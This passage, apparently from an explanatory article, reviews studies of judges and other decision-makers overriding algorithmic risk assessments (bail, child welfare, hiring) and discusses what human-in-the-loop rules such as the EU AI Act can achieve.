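The racial gap shrank from 4 points to 1, and the gender gap grew from 5 to 12. With samples of this size, either change could be due to chance, and Imai and colleagues call the evidence on gender only suggestive. They found signs that advice made the judge more lenient towards women at every risk level and stricter towards risky men, although the assessment does not use gender. As with the pooled averages in the maths-score experiment, gender-blind advice doesn't guarantee a smaller gender gap.

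A wider gap would not necessarily mean more bias here, since gender-blind scores may overstate women's risk.

Both papers use interim data from one county, so they can't rule out small effects. Other field studies also suggest modest effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 21 articles on risk assessment that found little evidence that effects differed by race or ethnicity, though its authors considered few of the studies good.

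### When people improve on the model

By overriding the tool, the Dane County judge seems to have spared defendants, particularly non-white ones, some of the unnecessary cash bail they would have faced under the tool's recommendations alone.

Differences in what the judges knew may partly explain why overrides look good in Wisconsin and bad in the mid-Atlantic city. The Wisconsin judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from lawyers about the person's job and family. In the city, judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing began, so they had less to add.

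The studies also measure different things. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's release rate to match each judge's. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the Wisconsin tool at its existing cut-off, which was stricter than the judge's. A tool can rank people well and still recommend cash bail too often. If so, the judge's lower error rate might only mean that the tool's cut-off was too strict, and lowering the strictness could fix much of the problem without judges overriding the tool.

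In another encouraging case, child welfare workers' overrides of an algorithm may reduce racial disparities and make decisions more accurate. Wang and colleagues also cite research by Riccardo Fogliato and co-authors, who found smaller racial and socioeconomic disparities in people's assisted decisions than in the models that advised them. Disparities could shrink simply because people only partly follow a model's advice, as could have happened in the rental experiment. Partly following the advice would be less likely to improve accuracy, unless the workers' own estimates contained information the model lacked. Greater accuracy is therefore better evidence that people are catching the model's mistakes than smaller disparities are.

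### Rules that require a human decision

Many rules and guidelines rely on a person to catch a model's errors. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems and disregard their output. Employers often keep a person involved anyway. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, an article about their experiment, argues that rules calling for a human in the loop are not enough because people cannot adequately spot and remove a model's bias.

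That seems right for a recruiter with a minute per résumé and no way to see the overall pattern. Advice that favours a white candidate over an equally good Black one looks unremarkable in a single case, and the bias shows only across hundreds of cases, which the vendor or the employer can examine. Fixing the model before anyone uses it will probably do more than asking recruiters to be vigilant, and the rental experiment gives reason to doubt that explanations would make up the difference.

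The court evidence supports a different worry, that a reviewer who overrides the model may make things worse. Removing the reviewer would be a mistake in Dane County, where the judge did better than the tool. In the other city, removing the reviewer would have reduced misconduct on average and probably narrowed the racial gap for most judges. A law that only requires a human to decide would keep the reviewer in both courts.

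A more useful rule would require evidence about the decisions people make with the model's advice. An agency could record each override, its direction and the group affected, which would reveal a pattern like the one in the invented court. It could also withhold the advice in a random share of cases, as Dane County did simply by using odd and even case numbers. The results may suggest using the advice selectively. For predicting new crimes, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the Wisconsin judge the scores was worthwhile only when several were high, though even the best such rule cut the error rate by just one percentage point.

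Closer public scrutiny is not an obvious substitute. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They went back to their usual habits soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed.

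Letting only the best judges override the algorithm would be difficult because they are hard to identify. Angelova and colleagues estimate that about one judge in ten should be allowed to override it, but their estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to show which ones. Neither a judge's experience nor how often they override the algorithm helps to identify them. Judges who had worked in law enforcement were less likely to be among the better ones, and no other background trait predicted skill.
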